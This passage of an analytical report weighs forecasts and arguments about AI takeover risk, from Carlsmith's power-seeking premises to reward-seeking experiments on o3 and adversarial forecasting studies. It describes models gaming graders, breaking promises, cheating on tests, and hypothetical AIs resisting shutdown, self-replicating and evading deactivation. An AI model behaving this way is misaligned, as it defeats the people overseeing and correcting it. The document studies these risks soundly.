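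The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, for a different reason. He notes that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which could have caused a one-off jump, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

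METR had further evidence that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that it saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months. METR added that its understanding had changed several times and that it was not confident. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

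AI very probably speeds up AI research, but a doubled pace doesn't prove that the loop will keep accelerating. A company that gives all its researchers good coding agents could get a large one-time gain and then continue at the new, steady pace. Rodriguez reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. If that share kept rising while progress stayed at twice the old rate, something else would be limiting progress. If the pace rose from twice to four times the old rate without a matching increase in computing power, s would probably be greater than d, at least for a while.

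Outsiders could track this if companies regularly published the necessary data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how the company divides its computing power, and how well people oversee its agents. The first two would need to appear next to a measure of progress that includes open-ended work, since METR's doubling applies only to well-specified tasks.

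### When, and whether at all

Several forecasters brought their dates forward because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. This means, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

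The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind too. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

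Others expect a much longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives even later dates.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
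| Lifland and colleagues | AI that could replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
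| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050, if it happens this century |

The forecasts are about different milestones, but that doesn't explain the spread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a less demanding milestone than Patel's, yet the panel's forecast was about two decades later than his. Timing may explain some of the difference, because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's report and the most striking results in mathematics.

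Lifland and colleagues extrapolated AI's research judgment, staff reports of productivity, and the share of research tasks Anthropic had automated, and most of the results fell between 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement shouldn't give the early forecasts extra weight, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company, and an error in those data could shift several of them together. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of the AI-driven acceleration they now infer from METR's report below 4%. Changing their forecast was reasonable, but such a large miss is also a reason to distrust the new dates.

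Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that many of the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small community, and that most people even in that community think extreme risks are more likely to be years away than months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who is worried himself, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He advises against any plan that depends on whether one arrives that year.

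A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive is different from a forecast of whether it will. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians assume that its milestone happens this century. Someone who gives that an 80% chance, and a 50% chance of it happening by 2047 if it does, should put the overall chance by 2047 at 40%, not 50%. A person could also be nearly certain that superintelligence will arrive eventually and still think that 2028 is far too early.

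The evidence for the two questions also differs. Time horizons and measurements of research speed mainly affect estimates of the date. If METR's time-horizon trend stopped tomorrow, the forecasts for 2027 would look much too early, but developers could still find another method in 2045. Ruling out superintelligence would require a reason why no machine could greatly exceed people across virtually all domains, and the arguments about ceilings apply to only some domains. The strongest practical evidence against its arrival would be a decades-long plateau below the level of the best human experts, despite far more computing power and several new approaches to AI.

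## Premises about what a superintelligence would do

An AI that was able to take over the world might have no reason to do it. Even if superintelligence arrives, the argument for a takeover needs at least four more premises:

1. The AI has goals that its developers did not intend.
2. Gaining power over people would serve those goals, and the AI acts on this.
3. Neither human safeguards nor other AI systems stop it.
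4. People can never undo the result.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how people usually connect these premises. Developers can't specify exactly what they want, much as King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. The AI therefore ends up with a somewhat different goal. Whatever that goal is, the AI can pursue it better if it keeps running and has more resources. When people notice the problem and try to switch the AI off or change its goal, it resists, and it succeeds because it is much better than they are at planning and persuasion.

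A failure involving an AI that wanted power would differ in kind from an industrial accident, because the AI would be working against the people trying to contain it. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

### Intelligence, goals and power

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. One reason for optimism is the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is right and then do it, but if the thesis is correct, this doesn't have to happen. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but it wouldn't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it had learned what people mean by "good".

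The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Carlsmith notes that the two could still be strongly correlated in practice. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which may make some goals far more likely than others. So the thesis refutes the claim that a superintelligence must be benevolent, but it doesn't show how likely a hostile one is.

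The other theoretical support is "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate goals. An AI with the goal of curing a disease and one with the goal of proving theorems can both achieve more if nobody switches them off. Swoboda and colleagues list four such intermediate goals: survival, more resources, better cognitive abilities, and keeping the final goal unchanged. Turner's theorem about idealised agents that keep their options open is a mathematical version of this idea.

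But a reason to gain power isn't always decisive. More money would help most people with most of their goals, yet few rob banks, because they fear getting caught or think it is wrong. An AI could also have goals that power does little to serve, such as a high score on its current task. Carlsmith therefore limits his version of the claim to agents that are strategic and make suitable kinds of plans. He also notes that an AI could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling things people want.

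In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems don't establish that AI systems are likely to seek power in ways that would disempower humanity. I think he is right about the theorems, but the informal argument for power-seeking doesn't need them. The weak point of that argument is the step from "power would be useful" to "the AI would take it". Greater ability makes this step more plausible, because a superintelligence would have less reason to fear getting caught. Its restraint would then depend mostly on what it valued, so the premise about unintended goals matters even more.

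### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report, the best-known attempt to put numbers on an argument of this kind, estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

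Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
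| Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the figures for the six premises unchanged.

He thinks that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release, which is one reason he gives only 40% to the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems. He also gives 40% to the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of all human power. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and people might well regain control after a disaster of that size.

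Changing a single premise can change the total substantially. A reader who thinks people would nearly always recover from such a disaster might lower the second 40% to 10%, which reduces the total to 1.3%. Raising it to 80% instead doubles the total to 10.3%. Raising the last premise from 95% to 100% adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to the original total.

Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the exact number. His low and high figures for all the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He adds that most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, which may distort his judgment.

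APS systems need to beat the best humans only at *some* tasks, so they don't have to be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. Carlsmith's 5% therefore isn't the probability of a takeover by a superintelligence. Some of it belongs to the intermediate class if less capable systems could also disempower humanity. The estimate also accounts for the chance that no APS systems get built. Assuming that they will be built raises it to 7.9%, which is the unrounded estimate divided by 0.65.

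Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems partly reflects the almost 50 years that researchers had, in 2021, to make progress before 2070. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had much less time, so the 40% should probably rise too.

### Two mistakes in the arithmetic

Multiplying the premises' probabilities works only if each probability assumes the earlier premises are true, as Carlsmith's figures do. A common mistake is to estimate each premise separately and multiply the results as if the premises were independent.

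Suppose, with invented numbers, that controlling advanced AI turns out to be either hard or easy, and that each is equally likely. If it is hard, each of four premises has a 90% chance of being true. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers any one premise alone will put it at 50%, and multiplying four of these gives 6%. But the premises tend to be true together. The correct answer is

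0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%

which is more than five times as high.

A trillion-dollar disaster could also make a complete takeover less likely, because it might frighten governments into banning the systems that caused it. Carlsmith expects some responses of this kind and cites nuclear accidents, after which countries such as the United States built fewer nuclear plants.

Estimating conditional probabilities is hard because it means imagining that all the earlier premises have already come true. The number of premises can also bias the result. People rarely feel confident enough to give a premise more than 90%, but ten premises at 90% each multiply to only 35%. To check for this, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The combined probability was again about 5%, though he admits he was already used to his original numbers. Using fewer premises can also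 mislead, since a single premise can hide several conditions that must all hold.

The other mistake is to treat one route to catastrophe as the only one. Carlsmith points out that his figure is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because one could still happen if some of his premises were false. For example, a company might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody thought looked attractive to use. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His figure also leaves out people who use AI to seize power for themselves.

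If three routes to an outcome have probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%, the chance that at least one happens is between 5% and 10%. It is 10% if no two can happen together, and 5% if the less likely ones happen only when the most likely one does. Showing that one route is improbable therefore doesn't show that the outcome is improbable, and adding up the probabilities of overlapping routes overestimates the chance of the outcome.

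### Evidence about unintended goals

Carlsmith had little direct evidence about what goals training produces. Researchers now have more, and the most relevant concerns "reward-seeking".

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers hope the model learns to do the task well, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. As long as the grader rewards the right things, the two kinds of model behave identically, so developers can't tell them apart by watching them work.

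Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

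| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, where the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law, the balance between the two sides changed comparatively little.

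To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built three models that each tried to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party every time on a set of short programming tasks. But the study covers only coding tasks, and nearly all the evidence about how reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run. I would rate the study "reasonable" for construct validity and "proceed with caution" for the other two under Uuk and colleagues' scoring rules. Those ratings make it weakly plausible evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking models.

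*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why this would happen. It uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. In a simple simulation, training rewarded only the quality of an action, but a second trait became more common whenever it was correlated with quality. A model could therefore acquire a trait that nobody rewarded, just as a company that hired only fast typists would end up with more pianists if pianists tended to type fast.

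Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework. It measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test claims they have mostly argued about in words. An earlier mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that training on more kinds of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, unlike a trick that works on only one.

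#### Evidence on the other side

Other results suggest that bad habits from training may not spread widely. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, ones that encourage cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model cheated eagerly on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere, refusing, for instance, to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with such requests if a prompt told it that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. That is only partly reassuring, since someone could present a dangerous request as a test.

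Training in good behaviour can also influence how a model behaves in situations developers did not train it on. OpenAI devoted a small part of a model's otherwise ordinary training to traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*.

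The newest models also cheat less. The security company Gray Swan found that across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Low rates are good news for users, but they are weaker evidence about goals, because a reward-seeking model that recognised the test and believed the testers wanted honesty would also score low. Højmark and colleagues recorded models reasoning this way, including one that planned to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

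#### Why this is only indirect evidence about superintelligence

These studies give some support to the premise that an AI will have goals its developers did not intend, at least for models without safety training. They give much less support to the premise that such goals lead to a takeover. A reward-seeker typically wants a high score on its current task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that separate copies of such a model generally don't share a goal, and that people could satisfy many of them without giving up much. A large group of AI systems would find it much harder to organize a takeover if each cared only about its own score.

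Redwood Research still expects reward-seekers to pose an enormous risk if they become far more capable than people. One reason is that a model that pursues only a high score gains nothing by behaving well where its behavior isn't graded. Another is that a sufficiently capable model could take control of the grading instead of doing the work, and then stop anyone from taking it back. Whether it would do so depends on how far ahead it planned, and experiments on o3 can't show how far ahead a superintelligence would plan. Developers may also have replaced today's training methods by the time anyone builds a superintelligence.

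### Which premise each side rejects

The strongest claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. In their view, developers can't choose what an AI system will want, because they grow it through training instead of designing it piece by piece. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having children, yet humans love ice cream and use contraception. They also argue that people couldn't learn from a first failure with a superintelligence, because no one would survive it.

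Being almost certain of this conclusion requires being almost certain of every premise. If each of the four has a 95% chance of being true given the earlier ones, there is still a 19% chance that no takeover happens. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the premises are closely linked, because they think the rest follows almost automatically if a system is vastly more capable than people and has different goals. Most of their confidence therefore depends on the claim that training can't produce the intended goals. The research on reward-seeking fits that claim, and OpenAI's results on beneficial traits are some evidence against it, though neither comes from a superintelligent system.

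Paul Christiano's conclusion is less absolute but more urgent. He co-invented the standard method of training models on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026). At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he relies heavily on the premise about unintended goals, but a high risk still leaves a chance that efforts to fix the training will succeed.

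In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects the premise that a superintelligent system wouldn't care about human values, such as the idea that killing all humans is wrong. The orthogonality thesis doesn't refute her, because she can accept that a hostile superintelligence is possible and still think that one trained on human culture is unlikely to be hostile. But her argument requires the system to care about human values, not just know them. The late version of o3 could presumably have explained why people should keep promises, but that wouldn't show that it cared about keeping them.

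In his paper on the theorems, Thorstad disputes the support for the premise that an AI would seek power. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he questions an earlier premise, that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people. If he is right about speed, the later premises become weaker too, because people would have more time to find unwanted goals while the systems were still weak enough to correct.

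Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the premise that nothing would stop a dangerous AI. In a podcast interview analysed in *Why They Disagree*, he predicts that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that it will block these attempts the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. This is a good reply to scenarios in which a single AI surprises a world with no defences. It is less convincing if companies train the defending systems by the same methods as the attacking one, because the defenders might then have the same unwanted goals. Carlsmith thinks AI systems might cooperate against people even if their objectives were fairly different.

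The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues on the same podcast that no safeguard could work forever. He compares the task to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. That standard is higher than safety requires, since people live with faulty software by repairing it. Yampolskiy answers that an existential failure leaves nobody to make the repair. So the two men, who both regard human extinction as unacceptable, disagree mainly about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

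Carlsmith's view of recovery falls between theirs. He thinks it plausible that AI systems will cause a series of increasingly serious incidents that people contain and learn from. But he warns that an AI with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until resisting people became worth the risk. The incidents people learned from would then come mostly from systems that didn't wait. He also considers an AI that has made so many copies of itself that people could remove them only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. People might then decide to share power with it, though he doubts the arrangement would be stable.

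A few people accept all of this but deny that the result would be a catastrophe, because they expect the AI systems that replace humanity to create a good future. The last of Carlsmith's six premises is that it would be a catastrophe, and he gives that premise a 5% chance of being false, which covers such views. He agrees that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but he wants people to choose it deliberately.

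The common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms does not contradict any of these premises. Thorstad also made this complaint in a 2024 blog post, arguing that technology companies use the subject to look responsible while they neglect the damage they already cause. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the boom in AI investment, and think it more likely that ChatGPT led to both. Even if the complaint is correct, it concerns how people divide their attention and does not make a takeover any less likely.

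## Deciding in advance what evidence would move a risk

OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot, and critics called it a badly secured test. Once people know a result, they can usually fit it into what they already believe. Suppose both sides had written down in 2025 their estimates of how likely AI agents were to attack another company without instructions by the end of 2026. The attack would then have surprised one side more than the other, and the gap between their estimates would show how much it should count as evidence.

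In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made experts' predictions checkable by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline. A good test also needs a judge and wording strict enough to exclude near misses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the US, UK or EU would stop or limit the launch of a new AI system for safety reasons. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released the models, but someone who had predicted only that "governments will step in" could have claimed to be right.

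The two sides must also expect different results. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains why this is hard in the case of a joint experiment by supporters of rival theories of consciousness. A theory may need extra assumptions to predict anything about a shared experiment, and its supporters then have little confidence in that prediction. Similarly, getting from "a superintelligence would seek power" to a prediction about next year's coding agents takes several assumptions. If the prediction fails, the error may be in one of those assumptions rather than in the claim about superintelligence.

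### How far a result should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the result if the claim is true) / (chance of the result if the claim is false)

To use it, convert the probability of the claim into odds, which are p/(1 − p), and multiply them by the ratio. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. (The evidence grades from Uuk and colleagues are a different thing, but a badly designed study usually has a ratio close to 1, because it could easily have produced the same result either way.)

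Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a worried reader thinks there is a 25% chance. They agree to test their views by whether independent investigators document, by the end of 2028, AI agents in ordinary use that notice people trying to shut them down and act to prevent it. Both think the chance of this is 60% if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and 20% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 60/20, or 3, if investigators document such a case, and 40/80, or 0.5, if they don't.

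| | Sceptic | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1% (odds of 1 to 99) | 25% (odds of 1 to 3) |
| Investigators document a case | 2.9% | 50% |
| No documented case by the deadline | 0.5% | 14.3% |

Both readers treat the evidence in the same way, but a documented case widens the gap between them from 24 percentage points to 47. So people can move further apart without either being unreasonable. Bringing the sceptic to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 99, which means more than four independent results of this strength. Ten studies of the same model are not independent.

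The average of someone's possible updated estimates, weighted by how likely they think each result is, must also equal their current estimate. The worried reader sees a 30% chance of a documented case, which would raise their estimate to 50%, and a 70% chance of none, which would lower it to 14.3%. The weighted average is 25%, where they started. Anyone who would be alarmed by a positive result must therefore be at least slightly reassured by a negative one. For the same reason, someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that evidence will raise it to 1%.

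All these numbers are judgments, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers are close to worthless for existential risk. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that these probabilities don't come from any validated method and make vague intuitions look precise. That is a good objection to relying on the 1% or the 25%, but a weaker one to the ratio, because two people who start from different probabilities can still argue usefully about whether a result is three times as likely under one view as under the other. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

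#### What a null result is worth

How much a null result should count depends on how likely the study was to detect a real effect. The laboratory trial of biology novices had a null result. If AI doubled the odds of finishing, the trial had about a 64% chance of missing it. If AI made no difference, the chance of a null result was about 95%, assuming the usual 5% rate of false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, so someone who had thought a doubling was as likely as no effect should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to 40%.

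A null result from a larger trial with a 90% chance of detecting the effect would have a ratio of about 0.1, so the same person should move from 50% to about 10%. Both trials would report "no significant difference", but the second would be much stronger evidence that AI doesn't help. The update would apply only to models like those in the trial, because a better model could still help.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

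In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a later version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

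The institute recruited 22 participants. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants debated on an online forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side.

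The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years.

| Forecast | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
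| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups' estimates hardly converged, and some of the changes had nothing to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

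Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. It is also not unusual for an adversarial collaboration to change few minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects, and only about 34% reported that anyone had changed their beliefs. Another 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

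#### The best shared crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of a risk. Participants and staff proposed about 250 cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030, and participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it was.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a typical participant's own best crux with a concerned person whose risk estimate starts at 25%. This person thinks the crux has a 20% chance of coming true. The estimate falls to 6.2% if it does and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't, which correspond to likelihood ratios of about 0.2 and 1.3. The person expects to learn only a little, because the large change is unlikely.

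The answer to a question can change one person's mind without reducing disagreement. For the concerned group, one of the most informative questions was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. Most sceptics wouldn't have changed their own estimates if that happened. They were more interested in whether superforecasters would change their minds.

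The best shared crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a project with similar objectives would conclude by December 31, 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models have all three of these abilities.

1. They can devise effective strategies for autonomous replication.
2. They can effectively acquire resources.
3. They can successfully evade deactivation when operating "in the wild".

The evaluators would have to demonstrate the abilities in real-world conditions or a close simulation, and would judge effectiveness by their own standards. If projects disagreed, a panel of experts would try to determine what most of them believed.

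Rosenberg and colleagues show how the crux would change the estimates of a typical pair, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant who puts it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, the sceptic's estimate would rise to 0.22% and the concerned participant's to 30.5%. If it didn't, their estimates would fall to 0.196% and 19.4%. These figures imply likelihood ratios for a positive finding of only 1.1 and 1.5, so neither thought it would be strong evidence. When each answer is weighted by how likely it was, the crux would close about 5% of the gap between them, or 1.2 of its 22.7 percentage points.

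Most of that small convergence would come from a negative finding, which would reassure the concerned participant. A positive finding would push the two further apart. Other sceptics would have reacted more strongly to one, and their group's median estimate would have risen from 0.1% to 1%. But the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance, compared with 25% in the concerned group. A positive finding would even have reassured some concerned participants, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time.

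As of December 2026 the question is still open, with no known verdict from METR that would settle it. The Hugging Face agents got hold of other people's machines, which is some evidence for the second ability. No AI is known to have copied itself elsewhere and kept running outside an experiment, and there is no public evidence that the Hugging Face agents resisted shutdown. The third condition is also ambiguous. An AI might meet it by renting servers from several companies, so that people who switched off one copy would miss the others. Or the condition might require breaking into secure computing clusters and hiding there, which would be much harder. The evaluators should choose between these readings before they have a result.

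The 5% figure depends on these participants and these questions. There were only 11 people on each side, the institute chose them because they disagreed, and they spent about ten minutes on most of the forecasts. They also considered each crux separately, so nobody knows how much they would have changed their forecasts if several surprising things had happened together.

A conditional forecast also doesn't show whether the condition would cause the change in risk, a problem discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A participant might expect strict new AI laws to reduce risk, yet raise their risk estimate after hearing that Congress had passed them, because something alarming had probably happened first. A crux can therefore be a useful warning sign without showing which policies would reduce risk.

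#### Four long-run disagreements

Most of the gap came from disagreements that no result by 2030 was likely to settle. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed humans in all relevant domains
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

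These correspond fairly closely to the premises about when superintelligence arrives and what it would do. They also explain how the groups could agree about AI's abilities in 2100 but differ by four centuries on when it would become dominant. Some sceptics thought that even if AI could do 95% of economically relevant work, many important tasks would still need people, and that physical skills would take longer than mental ones.

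These four disagreements stemmed from a difference in how the groups weighed evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. Such a sceptic should say which demonstration would be enough, and a worried reader should say how much time would have to pass without it before they felt reassured.

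### Forecasts of catastrophe in 2026

The institute's survey of May and June 2026 used an end point that is easier to observe. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Most people could survive such a catastrophe, even with over 800 million deaths, so the survey's figures can't be compared directly with those from 2023.

| Median expert's forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
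|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Someone who accepts these forecasts can learn a lot about the risk over the rest of the century by seeing which scenario has come true by 2030, because the estimate for 2100 differs fivefold between them. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so AI would account for most of the risk.

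The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about smaller disasters, which should provide evidence sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Forecasters most often expected this to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. For 2031, the figures were $46 billion and $70 billion.

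Small losses can test forecasts of large ones only if the same mechanism causes both. A fatal error in a hospital's software would be evidence about AI in critical infrastructure, but would show very little about whether AI systems seek power. Harford describes a newer project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses of many sizes, from a thousand deaths to a tenth of humanity. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If they are well calibrated on the small losses, we will have reason to trust them somewhat more on the large ones.

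### Predictions that have already failed

Several old predictions can now be checked, and many underestimated AI. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In the 2023 study, the median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. An OpenAI model solved one in 2026.

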